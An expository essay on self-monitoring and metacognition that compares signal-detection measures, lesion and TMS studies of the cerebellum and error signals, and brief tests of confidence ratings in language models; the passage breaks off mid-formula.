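# Whether self-monitoring depends on a mind's architecture or on its scale

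## What self-monitoring is and how it is measured

Self-monitoring is any process by which a system registers facts about its own processing or performance. People do it when they notice a slip of the tongue or hesitate over an answer they are not sure of. Psychologists study much of it under the name metacognition, and they have measured it in healthy people, patients with brain damage and other animals. Researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. All of this work raises the question of whether a system needs particular circuits to keep track of itself or gains the ability once it is large enough.

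Typing is an everyday example of self-monitoring, because a practised typist often feels a wrong keystroke before seeing it. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Investigate the Role of Visual Information* (Pinet and Nozari, 2020), 42 people typed words they heard, with just under two seconds for each word, and then said whether they had made an error. They reported 69% of their errors when they could see the screen and 54% when it stayed blank, so most of their awareness of errors did not depend on reading the result.

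That episode involves three abilities. Error detection is a signal inside the system that differs between its wrong and right responses, whether or not anyone reports it. In a separate experiment, Pinet and Nozari, in *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback*, recorded such a signal from the scalps of typists facing a blank screen. The signal, known as the error-related negativity, is a brief voltage dip around the moment of the wrong keystroke. Confidence is a graded estimate of how likely a response is to be right. The typist has it on correct words too, and feels surer of "because" than of "rhythmic". Self-report is a statement about one's own state or performance, such as "I hit the wrong key".

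These abilities usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 typing errors and looked at the responses in which the typist had pressed backspace. In 19% of those responses in one dataset and 10% in the other, the typist then reported no error, although the instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted. Forgetting probably doesn't explain this, because people tend to forget the middle of a sequence more than its ends, and the unreported corrections showed no such pattern. So some process detected the error and started to correct it without producing a report. A person or a machine can also say "I'm certain" without having any internal estimate of certainty.

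### Architecture and scale

Architecture here means which parts a system has and how signals can pass between them. Scale means the number of neurons in a brain, or the number of parameters in a model together with the data and computation used to train it. Two brains with the same number of neurons can have different architectures, and one language model can be a hundred times larger than another with exactly the same architecture.

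Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. This list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The resulting internal state, called the residual stream, carries the earlier layers' adjustments forward to later layers. One part of each layer, attention, lets the state at one position in the text draw on the states at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Within a single pass, signals move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer can affect an early one only through the token the model produces. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, and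 large models have billions of them. Developers set them first through pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then through post-training, which turns this "base model" into an assistant.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that self-monitoring depends on architecture may mean quite different things, and evidence for one version often gets used to support another.

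The narrowest architectural claim is that self-monitoring needs a particular piece of brain tissue, such as the front part of the prefrontal cortex. Damage there that ruined a patient's confidence judgments but not their performance on the task would support this claim, provided that similar damage elsewhere did not have the same effect. A patient who lacked the tissue but monitored normally would count against it. An animal that never had the structure but passed the same test would count only against the claim about minds in general, because the human brain could still depend on the region.

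A looser version of the claim requires a particular pattern of connections but not a particular tissue. Perhaps a copy of each command has to reach a circuit that can compare it with what happened, whether that circuit is made of neurons or silicon. The best test would compare two systems of equal size and equal training, only one of which has the connection. Cutting the connection while leaving both ends intact would be nearly as good. If the system without the connection monitored itself just as well, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

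Another possibility is that self-monitoring depends on the right training pressure, meaning what the training rewards rather than how much training there is, which is a matter of scale. An animal that loses food whenever it bets on a wrong guess has much more reason to learn when it is guessing than a model that is rewarded only for correct answers. Researchers can test this by keeping the network fixed, changing the reward and seeing whether self-monitoring appears. Finding it in a system that never faced such pressure would count against the idea.

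If size alone is enough for self-monitoring, self-monitoring should improve as models grow within a family that shares one design and one training recipe. A large model that monitored itself no better than a small one in the same family would be evidence against this claim. So would a small brain lesion that removed the ability but spared almost all the neurons.

Self-monitoring could require particular tissue, connections and training all at once. The claim about size is of a different kind and is harder to isolate, because a bigger network may learn the necessary connections by itself. Growth would then produce the ability only by producing those connections, and an experimenter would have to find and disable them to know. Larger systems also tend to be better at the task, and most simple measures of self-monitoring rise with task performance. A system can therefore appear to know itself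 better when it has only become better at the task.

### Measuring performance: d′

The standard tools for avoiding this trap come from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed to judge how well radar operators tell aircraft from noise. *Confidence and metacognition* (Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues, 2024) explains the theory with a simple task in which a person watches a noisy cloud of dots and says whether it is drifting left or right.

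The theory assumes that each display produces internal evidence, which can be pictured as a point on a line. Points further to the right favour the answer "right". Because nervous systems are noisy, the same display gives a different point each time. Over many trials, the points from leftward displays form one bell curve and those from rightward displays form another, and the two overlap. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "right" whenever the evidence falls beyond it. Because the curves overlap, some points fall on the wrong side of the criterion and lead to errors.

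The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. Nobody can see the curves, but the answers are enough to work it out:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of rightward displays that the person called "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of leftward displays called "right". The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has z values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.0.

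Now suppose the same person starts saying "right" at the slightest hint. Hits rise to 93%, false alarms rise to 31%, and overall accuracy slips from 84% to 81%. The z values are now 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still 2.0. The person sees as well as before but says "right" more readily, and d′, unlike percent correct, separates these two things. The same arithmetic works for any yes-or-no judgment. When Pinet and Nozari applied it to their typists' error reports, d′ fell from 2.9 with the screen visible to 2.1 with it blank, while the criterion hardly moved, so the typists had lost information about their errors and had not just become more reluctant to report them.

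### Measuring confidence: the type 2 comparison

In this picture, an answer is more likely to be right the further the evidence lies from the criterion, so an observer can use that distance as a measure of certainty. Rival models of how brains compute confidence start from this idea. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the resulting confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with a second-order or "type 2" comparison, which compares confidence with the correctness of the answer, whereas the ordinary "type 1" comparison compares the answer with the world.

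If a person gives 80 correct answers and 20 incorrect ones, and is highly confident in 60 of the correct answers and 5 of the incorrect ones, the type 2 hit rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The type 2 false-alarm rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Putting these two rates straight into the formula for d′, as some researchers have done, is a mistake. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, and that the curves for correct and incorrect answers cannot have that shape if the curves for left and right do.

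A safer method assumes nothing about shape. On a confidence scale of several steps, the researcher first counts only the top step as "high", then the top two, and so on, and plots the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false-alarm rate for each cutoff. The points trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

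The area under the type 2 curve corrects for people's general tendency to report low or high confidence, but it still has the problem described above. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who performs at chance. That person gets half the answers right by luck, and nothing inside them distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Their metacognitive sensitivity has to be zero, however good their insight might be on another task. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked this on three existing datasets of human confidence ratings. All five uncorrected measures Rahnev examined, including the area under the type 2 curve, rose steeply as the task got easier, with average effects between about 1.3 and 3 standard deviations.

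### Correcting for performance: meta-d′

The usual remedy is a measure called meta-d′. Given a person's d′ and criterion, signal detection theory predicts the type 2 curve of an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence behind the decision when rating confidence. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and these curves do not overlap, so a researcher can find the ideal curve that matches the person's real ratings. The d′ for that curve is the person's meta-d′. It has the same units as d′, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency.

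If a system has a d′ of 2.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, its efficiency (meta-d′/d′) is 0.6. With no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 2.0 means about 84% correct. But the system's confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2, who would get about 73% correct. On Fleming and Lau's reading, 40% of the evidence available for the decision is lost by the time of the rating. A larger system with a d′ of 3.0 and a meta-d′ of 1.8 has a higher type 2 area because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Its efficiency is still 0.6, so all of that improvement comes from being better at the task.

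The choice between these measures can change the result of a real comparison. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked three language models to make simple two-way judgments and rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were informative but never ideal. In one comparison, the two measures disagreed. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging whether sentences were positive or negative, had a larger type 2 area than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. DeepSeek's area was larger because its task was easier. Servajean and Servajean decline to say whether such ratings reflect genuine self-monitoring. They are right to, because a model that had learned which questions are hard for everyone would score well on these measures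 without consulting its own state.

The ratio also has weaknesses. It suits two-choice tasks, and it can exceed 1 if extra information arrives between the answer and the rating. Rahnev found that it slightly overcorrects, giving somewhat lower scores on easier tasks. For studies of individuals, its low reliability is a bigger concern. When Rahnev compared the same people's ratios on different days, using 400 trials each time, the reliability was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the 17 measures Rahnev assessed had every property a researcher would want.

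### Calibration is something else

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Calibration alone does not show self-knowledge, because a system can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong.

To see how, group the answers by the confidence attached to them. Let N_j be the number of answers given with confidence f_j, let c_j be the share of those that are right, and let c be the share right overall, out of N answers:

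calibration error = (1/N) Σ N_j (f_j − c_j)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ N_j (c_j − c)²

Calibration error is small when stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Resolution is large when different levels of confidence go with different success rates. Two systems can both get 60% of their answers right and still differ on both measures. One says "60% sure" about every answer. The other, an example from Fleming and Lau, says "90% sure" whenever it is right and "80% sure" whenever it is wrong.

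| | Always "60%" | "90%" if right, "80%" if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.262 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Area under type 2 curve | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average squared error of confidence (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.262 |

The system that gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its errors. The other system is badly overconfident, yet anyone who learned that its 80% answers are wrong could catch every mistake. The Brier score, a popular overall measure shown in the bottom row, is still better for the first system. Overconfidence of this sort is also much easier to fix, because relabelling the confidence scale is enough, whereas relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same confidence.

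### What brain damage can show

These measures show how well a system monitors itself, but not which of its parts are responsible for it. For the human brain, much of the evidence on that comes from injuries. Brain scans mostly show which regions are active while a person does something, and a region can be active without being needed. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, argues for studying lesions because if a behaviour disappears when a region is damaged, the region was necessary for it, at least in that brain.

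The simplest such finding is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Fleming and Dolan (2012) describe an early example in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, were worse than other amnesic patients at predicting which answers they would recognise later. The two groups recognised equally many answers, so poor memory alone cannot explain the difference. But monitoring may simply be more vulnerable than memory to anything that impairs the brain.

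A double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only the first ability and damage to another impairs only the second, answers that objection. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, pair two studies that show this. Patients with damage low on the inner side of the right prefrontal cortex were poor at predicting whether they would recognise a word, but normal at judging afterwards whether the word they had recalled was correct. Patients with damage on the outer side showed the opposite pattern.

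Suppose that a single quantity, such as general brain health, drives both abilities, and that more of it never makes either one worse. If the first group does worse than the second on predictions, it must have less of that quantity. If it also does better on judgments made afterwards, it must have more. Both cannot be true, so at least two processes are at work. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this formally. The proof does not show that each process has its own module, since networks without separate modules can also produce double dissociations, as *Systemic neuropsychology* points out. The proof also assumes the same two measures in both groups. The two prefrontal studies used different materials, sentences in one and faces in the other, so together they are suggestive but well short of conclusive.

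The other difficulty is small samples, because patients with damage confined to one region are rare. Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings*, started with 360 stroke survivors and a known link between damage in one area and trouble articulating speech. They drew thousands of random samples of 30 to 360 patients and repeated the same analysis on each. Small samples could greatly overestimate or underestimate the link. Journals mostly print significant results, and in a small study only an unusually large estimate is likely to reach significance, so the published effects will tend to be too big. Small studies can just as easily miss a real effect. If a dozen patients with damage to some region show normal confidence judgments, that is weak evidence that the region is not needed, particularly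 when each patient's score might have been different the next day.

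## How the cerebellum predicts outcomes and registers mismatches

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the skull. People with damage to it often overshoot when reaching for a cup and walk unsteadily, and for a long time researchers studied it mainly as part of the motor system. According to a leading theory, it predicts the result of each command before the result arrives, which could help a brain register a mistake very early. It also contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so the abilities people keep after losing it are evidence about whether self-monitoring depends on the number of neurons.

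### The circuit

When the cerebral cortex sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the cerebellum through a relay in the brainstem. The copy arrives along mossy fibres, which also carry sensory information about the position of the body and the state of the world when the cortex issued the command.

The mossy fibres excite granule cells, the smallest and most numerous neurons in the brain. Each granule cell takes input from only about four mossy fibres, so it tends to respond to one combination of inputs, such as a command to lift together with the feel of a heavy cup. Its output fibre rises towards the surface, splits into a T and runs sideways as a parallel fibre, crossing the flat, fan-shaped branches of many Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives contacts from more than 100,000 parallel fibres. These contacts vary in strength, and the cell's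 firing rate reflects their weighted total.

Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues explain in *The Role of the Human Cerebellum for Learning* (2024) that Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. These cells inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, clusters of neurons that excite many regions outside the cerebellum. Some of this output returns to the cerebral cortex through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain.

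Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre, which comes from a brainstem structure called the inferior olive and winds around the cell's branches. When the climbing fibre fires, the Purkinje cell produces a distinctive burst. In the standard theory, which David Marr and James Albus developed around 1970, this burst is a teaching signal. It occurs when there has been an error, and it weakens the parallel-fibre contacts that were active just beforehand. When the same combination of command and circumstances recurs, the Purkinje cell fires less and the nuclei it inhibits become more active. Contacts that are active without a climbing-fibre burst can grow stronger again. Experiments on rodents have since found that climbing fibres also respond to rewards, which suggests that the teaching signal may not be limited to movement errors.

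### Learning to predict

A forward model is a circuit that predicts the outcome of a command. Popa and Ebner (2019), in *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors*, count it among the more successful frameworks for understanding the cerebellum. Such predictions are useful because sensory signals take time to reach the brain, and a moving hand has already changed position when its signals arrive.

The simplest rule for learning a prediction is to move it part of the way towards whatever happened:

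new prediction = old prediction + α × (actual outcome − old prediction)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prediction moves. If α is 0.5 and someone expects a cup to rise 10 cm but it rises 6 cm, the next prediction is 8 cm.

A Purkinje cell has to spread this correction over many contacts. Let x_i be the activity of parallel fibre i and w_i the strength, or weight, of its contact:

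prediction = Σ w_i x_i

change in w_i = α × (actual outcome − prediction) × x_i

A silent fibre has an x of 0, so its weight stays the same. Only the fibres that contributed to the wrong prediction change.

Suppose that fibre A is active whenever a person issues a certain command to lift a cup, and that fibre B is active only if the cup is full. The command raises an empty cup by 10 cm and a full one by 6 cm. The person has so far lifted only empty cups, so A starts with a weight of 10 and B with a weight of 0. With α at 0.5, learning goes like this:

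| Lift | Cup | Predicted (cm) | Actual (cm) | Error | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | 10 | 6 | −4 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | Empty | 8 | 10 | +2 | 9 | −2 |
| 3 | Full | 7 | 6 | −1 | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | Empty | 8.5 | 10 | +1.5 | 9.25 | −2.5 |
| 5 | Full | 6.75 | 6 | −0.75 | 8.88 | −2.88 |

The errors shrink for each kind of cup, and the weights eventually settle at 10 and −4, which give the right answer for both. (Real parallel fibres only excite, but they also excite small neurons that inhibit Purkinje cells, so their net effect can be negative.) The rule can only learn about a situation if some fibre is active in that situation and not in others, which may be why the cerebellum needs so many granule cells.

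Behaviour and neural recordings both fit the idea that the cerebellum acts as a forward model. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes an experiment in which people tracked a moving target with the wrist. In patients with ataxia, the loss of coordination that follows cerebellar damage, the predictive part of the movement was later and less accurate than in healthy people. In a monkey making wrist movements, the same research group found that the current output of the dentate nucleus, the largest of the deep nuclei, predicted the mossy-fibre input that the cerebellum would receive later. A forward model should produce this relationship, but the recordings came from only one monkey.

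A movement can be a mistake without producing a prediction error. When someone presses the left key but the right one was correct, the finger may still go where the command sent it, as the forward model predicted. To register the mistake, the brain has to compare the response it is making with the one the task called for. The cerebellum could help with this comparison, because a prediction based on the efference copy would be available before any sensation from the finger. If so, cerebellar damage should weaken the brain's earliest error signals, while slower ways of noticing a mistake might survive.

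### Error signals in patients

Researchers have tested this with electrodes on the scalp. The error-related negativity (ERN), the voltage dip that Pinet and Nozari recorded in typists, peaks within about 100 milliseconds of a wrong response, so early that it probably relies on internal information such as an efference copy. A voltage rise, the error positivity (Pe), follows at about 200 to 400 milliseconds and is more closely tied to awareness of the error.

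*Cerebellar lesions alter performance monitoring on the antisaccade task* (Peterburs, Gajda and colleagues, 2012) compared eight people who had damage from cerebellar strokes to 22 healthy people. In the antisaccade task, a target appears on one side and the person has to look to the other, so a glance at the target is an error. The patients made about as many errors as the healthy group, but their eye movements started later. The voltage difference between wrong and right responses was smaller than normal in the ERN period and larger in the Pe period. Peterburs and colleagues suggest that slower and more conscious checking compensated for a weak early signal.

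Most of the early effect came from correct trials, on which the patients had a larger dip than the healthy group, rather than from a weaker reaction to errors. The Pe difference was also larger mainly because the patients' Pe was smaller on correct trials. The early signal distinguished wrong responses from right ones less well, which is a real loss of error detection. But *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage* points out that healthy people also show a smaller ERN and a larger dip on correct trials when they lack the information to tell whether they responded correctly. The patients may have had poorer information about which eye movement they had just made, which would fit a damaged forward model quite well.

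In *A cerebellar role in performance monitoring*, published three years later, Peterburs, Thürling and colleagues (2015) gave an antisaccade task to 16 patients with cerebellar degeneration, in which the tissue wastes away over years, and 16 healthy people. These patients made more errors than the healthy group and had a smaller ERN, but their Pe was preserved. Peterburs and colleagues think that the brain can reorganise after a stroke, which happens once, but that a disease that keeps advancing interferes with this. In brain scans, higher error rates were associated with tissue loss towards the back and sides of the cerebellum. The associations with ERN and Pe size were weaker and involved partly different areas. The ERN tends to shrink as errors become more frequent, so the patients' higher error rate could explain some of the reduction.

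Tunc, Baginski and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive coding and adaptive behavior in patients with genetically determined cerebellar ataxia*, got a rather different result. Their participants did a flanker task, indicating the direction of a central arrowhead while ignoring the arrowheads around it. The analysis covered 20 patients and 27 healthy people. The patients were slower (450 milliseconds against 367) but about as accurate, and they slowed down after errors as the healthy people did. Their ERN did not differ reliably from normal (p = 0.14), and the difference between wrong and right responses in the ERN period showed only a trend (p = 0.077). The Pe, however, averaged 0.9 microvolts in patients and 3.0 in healthy people (p = 0.006).

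The study by Tunc and colleagues does not firmly establish either of its conclusions, that forward models are largely intact in these diseases and that awareness of errors is disturbed. With groups of this size, a p-value of 0.077 is compatible with a moderate effect or with none. Their other evidence for intact forward models was a normal brain response to unexpected tones, but predicting a tone doesn't require a copy of one's own motor command. They inferred the loss of awareness from the Pe, and patients were not asked to report their errors during the task. The patients also had eight different genetic diseases among them, some of which damage other parts of the brain. Those with more severe dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions often linked to the basal ganglia, had a smaller Pe.

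The Pe difference was larger than normal after stroke, about normal in one group with degeneration and smaller than normal in another. These results are too inconsistent to show that the later, more conscious stage always survives cerebellar damage. There is better evidence for a weaker early signal, because the signal was weaker in all three comparisons, although only two of those differences are statistically reliable.

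### Learning from feedback

People often cannot tell that a choice was wrong, because they haven't yet learned which choice is right. They then depend on feedback, and they learn from how far the feedback differs from what they expected. Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors*, tested whether the cerebellum helps register this mismatch. They studied 21 patients whose degeneration appeared to be confined to the cerebellum and 25 healthy people.

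Participants saw abstract shapes and learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each. For the learnable shapes, the correct button earned 20 cents on 90% of trials and lost 10 cents on the rest. Berlijn and colleagues used the update rule given earlier to estimate what each person expected on every trial. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a prediction of 0.8 gives an error of 0.2 after a win and −0.8 after a loss.

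In the healthy group, a brain response about a quarter of a second after a win varied with how unexpected the win was. In the patients it did not, and two later responses also showed no detectable relation to the size of the prediction error. The patients' brain responses still distinguished wins from losses, so registering whether an outcome is good seems to depend less on the cerebellum than registering how surprising it is.

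Despite this, the patients learned about as well as the healthy group. Accuracy across both groups rose from 60% in the first block to 78% in the last, with no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps a brain doesn't need finely graded prediction errors when the right answers stay the same throughout. But *Subcortical contributions to associative learning and cognitive control in cerebellar degeneration* reports that 27 patients learned more slowly from feedback and made more errors than 28 healthy people. Those patients also had a smaller right caudate, a part of the basal ganglia important for learning from rewards, so damage to the cerebellum may not have been the only cause.

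### Disrupting the healthy cerebellum

Patients differ from healthy people in many ways, and their brains have had months or years to adapt. Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids both problems. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that disturbs activity in the tissue below, so researchers can compare the same person with and without the pulse.

In *Cerebellar Single‐Pulse TMS Differentially Affects Early and Late Error Processing*, Huvermann, Berlijn and colleagues (2025) gave 24 healthy young adults single pulses of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The pulses went to the left side of the cerebellum in one session and to the top of the head, as a control, in another session at least two days apart. Over 336 trials, participants tried to learn which button to press for each of four Chinese characters. Two characters had a correct answer, which was rewarded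 80% of the time, and the other two gave random feedback. On each trial the pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the character appeared or 100 milliseconds before the feedback.

Early in the task, the ERN did not differ between errors and correct responses in either session, as expected when participants did not yet know the answers. Late in the task, there was a clear difference of about 1.9 microvolts with control stimulation, but with cerebellar stimulation the difference was about 0.75 microvolts and not statistically reliable. The Pe changed in the opposite direction, but only when the pulse followed the character. In that case, the difference between errors and correct responses was about 2.3 microvolts with cerebellar stimulation and 0.7 with control stimulation. Accuracy was the same in both sessions.

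This is the best evidence that the cerebellum causes part of the early error signal. The larger Pe is harder to explain. It resembles the pattern in the stroke patients, but the healthy participants' brains had no time to reorganise. Huvermann and colleagues suggest that a slower process may have compensated immediately, or that the Pe may have overshot, much as the movements of cerebellar patients do, so that errors registered as more important than they were. The sizes of the ERN and the Pe on individual trials were almost unrelated, and the effect on the Pe remained after the researchers took the ERN into account, so the weak early signal cannot fully explain the strong later one.

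The timing is puzzling too, because the pulse after the character usually preceded the response by several hundred milliseconds, before there was any error to detect. Yet *Cerebellar Contributions to Prediction Error Processing in Reinforcement Learning* (Huvermann, 2025) describes a flanker experiment in which only pulses close to the time of the ERN weakened it. The cerebellum may contribute at different times in different tasks. The control site is another concern, because pulses to the top of the head may reduce activity in the frontal region that probably generates the ERN.

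### The neuron-count argument

In these experiments, the cerebellum plays a part in fast error detection, but a fairly modest one for its number of cells. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues dissolved the tissue of four human brains and counted the cell nuclei. They estimated about 86 billion neurons per brain, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

People with severe cerebellar damage can still describe what they are doing, how they feel and what they find difficult. So can even some people born without a cerebellum, a very rare condition called cerebellar agenesis. Doctors in China described a woman of 24 who came to hospital with dizziness and nausea and told them she had walked unsteadily for most of her life. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had learned to walk and speak years later than other children, and her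 speech was slightly slurred, but she could give a sensible account of her symptoms.

If self-monitoring depended simply on the number of neurons, being born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about four-fifths of them, should have been devastating. This argument works well against that crude claim about size but is weaker against more careful versions. A brain that develops without a cerebellum may hand some of its work to other regions, so such cases are weak evidence of what the cerebellum does in everyone else. Neurons also differ in how many connections they have. The cerebellum has perhaps 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, each with somewhat over 100,000 parallel-fibre contacts, so the main set of connections in its cortex comes to a few trillion. Common estimates for the cerebral cortex are above 100 trillion. Measured by connections, the cerebellum is therefore a small part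 of the brain.

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch explain the same facts through wiring. Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another so thoroughly that it cannot be divided without loss. The theory's measure of this, Φ (phi), reflects how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. The cerebellar cortex should have a low Φ because it consists of many similar modules that work side by side and exchange few signals with one another. Signals mostly pass through it in one direction, whereas regions of the cerebral cortex send signals back and forth over long distances. On this account, adding more cerebellar modules would increase the number of neurons but add hardly any consciousness.

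This architectural explanation concerns consciousness, which is different from self-monitoring. Pinet and Nozari's study of typists showed that error detection can occur without a report, and the cerebellum appears to register mismatches all the time without producing any experience of doing so. Tononi and Koch's account could therefore help explain why self-report survives the loss of the cerebellum, but only if self-report depends on the kind of integration they describe. The theory is also much disputed, and nobody can calculate Φ for anything close to the size of a brain.

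### How far the cerebellum reaches

*Cerebellar Contributions to Social Cognition in ASD* describes how separate parts of the cerebellum form closed loops with separate parts of the cerebral cortex. Signals travel from the cortex to the cerebellum through the pons, in the brainstem, and return through the thalamus. The front of the cerebellum connects with areas that control movement, and the back and sides connect with areas involved in thought. Because the cerebellum's cellular structure is nearly uniform, many researchers suspect that it performs the same operation on all its inputs. If that operation is prediction, the cerebellum could support judgments and plans as well as movements.

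Damage along these loops affects self-monitoring. Patients with strokes in the thalamus had a smaller ERN, made more errors on the antisaccade task and were less aware of their errors. But the thalamus also relays signals from many other regions, so damage to the cerebellar connection may not be the cause.

Cerebellar damage can also impair thinking. In 1998, Schmahmann and Sherman described 20 patients with problems in planning, spatial reasoning, language and emotion, a pattern they named the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (Ahmadian, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2019) later pooled ten studies with 212 patients and 209 healthy people. The patients did significantly worse on five of twelve tests, including listing words under time pressure and arranging blocks to match a pattern. These results rule out a purely motor role for the cerebellum.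 But the tests only measure performance, so they don't show whether the patients knew when they were doing badly.

Contaldi, Sensi and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological and neuropsychological assessment of cognition in spinocerebellar ataxia type 1 patients*, studied something closer to self-monitoring. Spinocerebellar ataxia type 1 is an inherited disease that mainly damages the cerebellum. The researchers gave 16 patients a questionnaire designed to detect unawareness of one's own movement problems, and six (37.5%) scored in the abnormal range. Patients with worse ataxia were no more likely to score badly. The sample was so small that two patients more or fewer would change the rate to 50% or 25%, and the healthy comparison group did not take this part of the assessment. The disease can also affect other parts of the nervous system, and there were no brain scans to show where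 the damage was. Even if the questionnaire results are accurate, ten of the 16 patients had a normal awareness of their difficulties.

Some evidence also links the cerebellum to confidence. Pu, Heleven and colleagues (2020), in *The posterior cerebellum supports the explicit sequence learning linked to trait attribution*, scanned 25 healthy adults who memorised the order of six sentences about a person or an object and then rated how sure they were of their answers. Activity in Crus I, a region towards the back and side of the cerebellum, varied with confidence about the order only for sentences about people, and only when participants had 40 seconds to learn them rather than 20. Peterburs and colleagues also found a link between tissue loss in Crus I and the Pe in patients with degeneration. But scans show only activity, and an effect in one of four conditions does not suggest a general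 confidence circuit.

None of these patient studies reports metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′). The other measures cannot replace it, because the early error signal may weaken while confidence stays just as informative, and a patient who underestimates a movement disorder may still judge individual answers well. Measuring efficiency would require a two-choice task that depends little on movement, with confidence ratings over several hundred trials and difficulty adjusted so that patients and healthy people are equally accurate.

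## From a fast error signal to noticing an error

The cerebellum may supply predictions, but the ERN itself most likely comes from the medial frontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes where the two hemispheres face each other. The two regions there that matter most for errors are the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, deep in the gap between the hemispheres, and the pre-supplementary motor area, just above it, which helps to prepare movements. The ERN begins at about the time the muscles for the wrong response start to contract. Pezzetta, Wokke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Doing it Wrong* that it appears whether people respond with their hands, feet, eyes or voice, so it is not specific to any one set of muscles.

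Such a fast signal might help a person do better on the next attempt, serve as the first step towards noticing the error, or do both. Studies of people with brain damage suggest that one of these functions can be impaired without the other.

### Two accounts of the early signal

Suppose the central arrow in a flanker task points right and the arrows around it point left. The surrounding arrows create a tendency to press the left key, and sometimes the person presses it before the central arrow has had its full effect. The brain keeps processing the display after the press, and the tendency to press the right key keeps growing.

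In 2001, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the cingulate cortex registers conflict, which occurs when two incompatible responses are active at once. In its simplest form, the amount of conflict at any moment is a product:

conflict = activation of wrong response × activation of correct response

(The full model also multiplies this by the strength of the inhibition between the two responses, which stays constant.) With invented numbers, an error might unfold like this:

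| Time from key press (ms) | Wrong response | Correct response | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| +50 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| +150 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Conflict peaks just after a wrong key press, when the ERN appears. With a correct press, most of the conflict comes before the press and dies away afterwards. On this account, the circuit doesn't need a separate part to detect errors, because conflict after a response is high on errors and low otherwise.

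Dumsky, in *Unraveling Early Error Processing*, sets out another, less obvious prediction of the account. A display that strongly activates the wrong response should produce more conflict before correct responses but less after errors. In the example, if the correct response had recovered only to 0.3 by 50 milliseconds, conflict then would have been 0.21 instead of 0.42.

Holroyd and Coles proposed a different account in 2002, based on reward prediction errors. These resemble the prediction errors that Berlijn and colleagues estimated in cerebellar patients, but they can arise before any feedback, as soon as things start to look worse than expected:

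δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)

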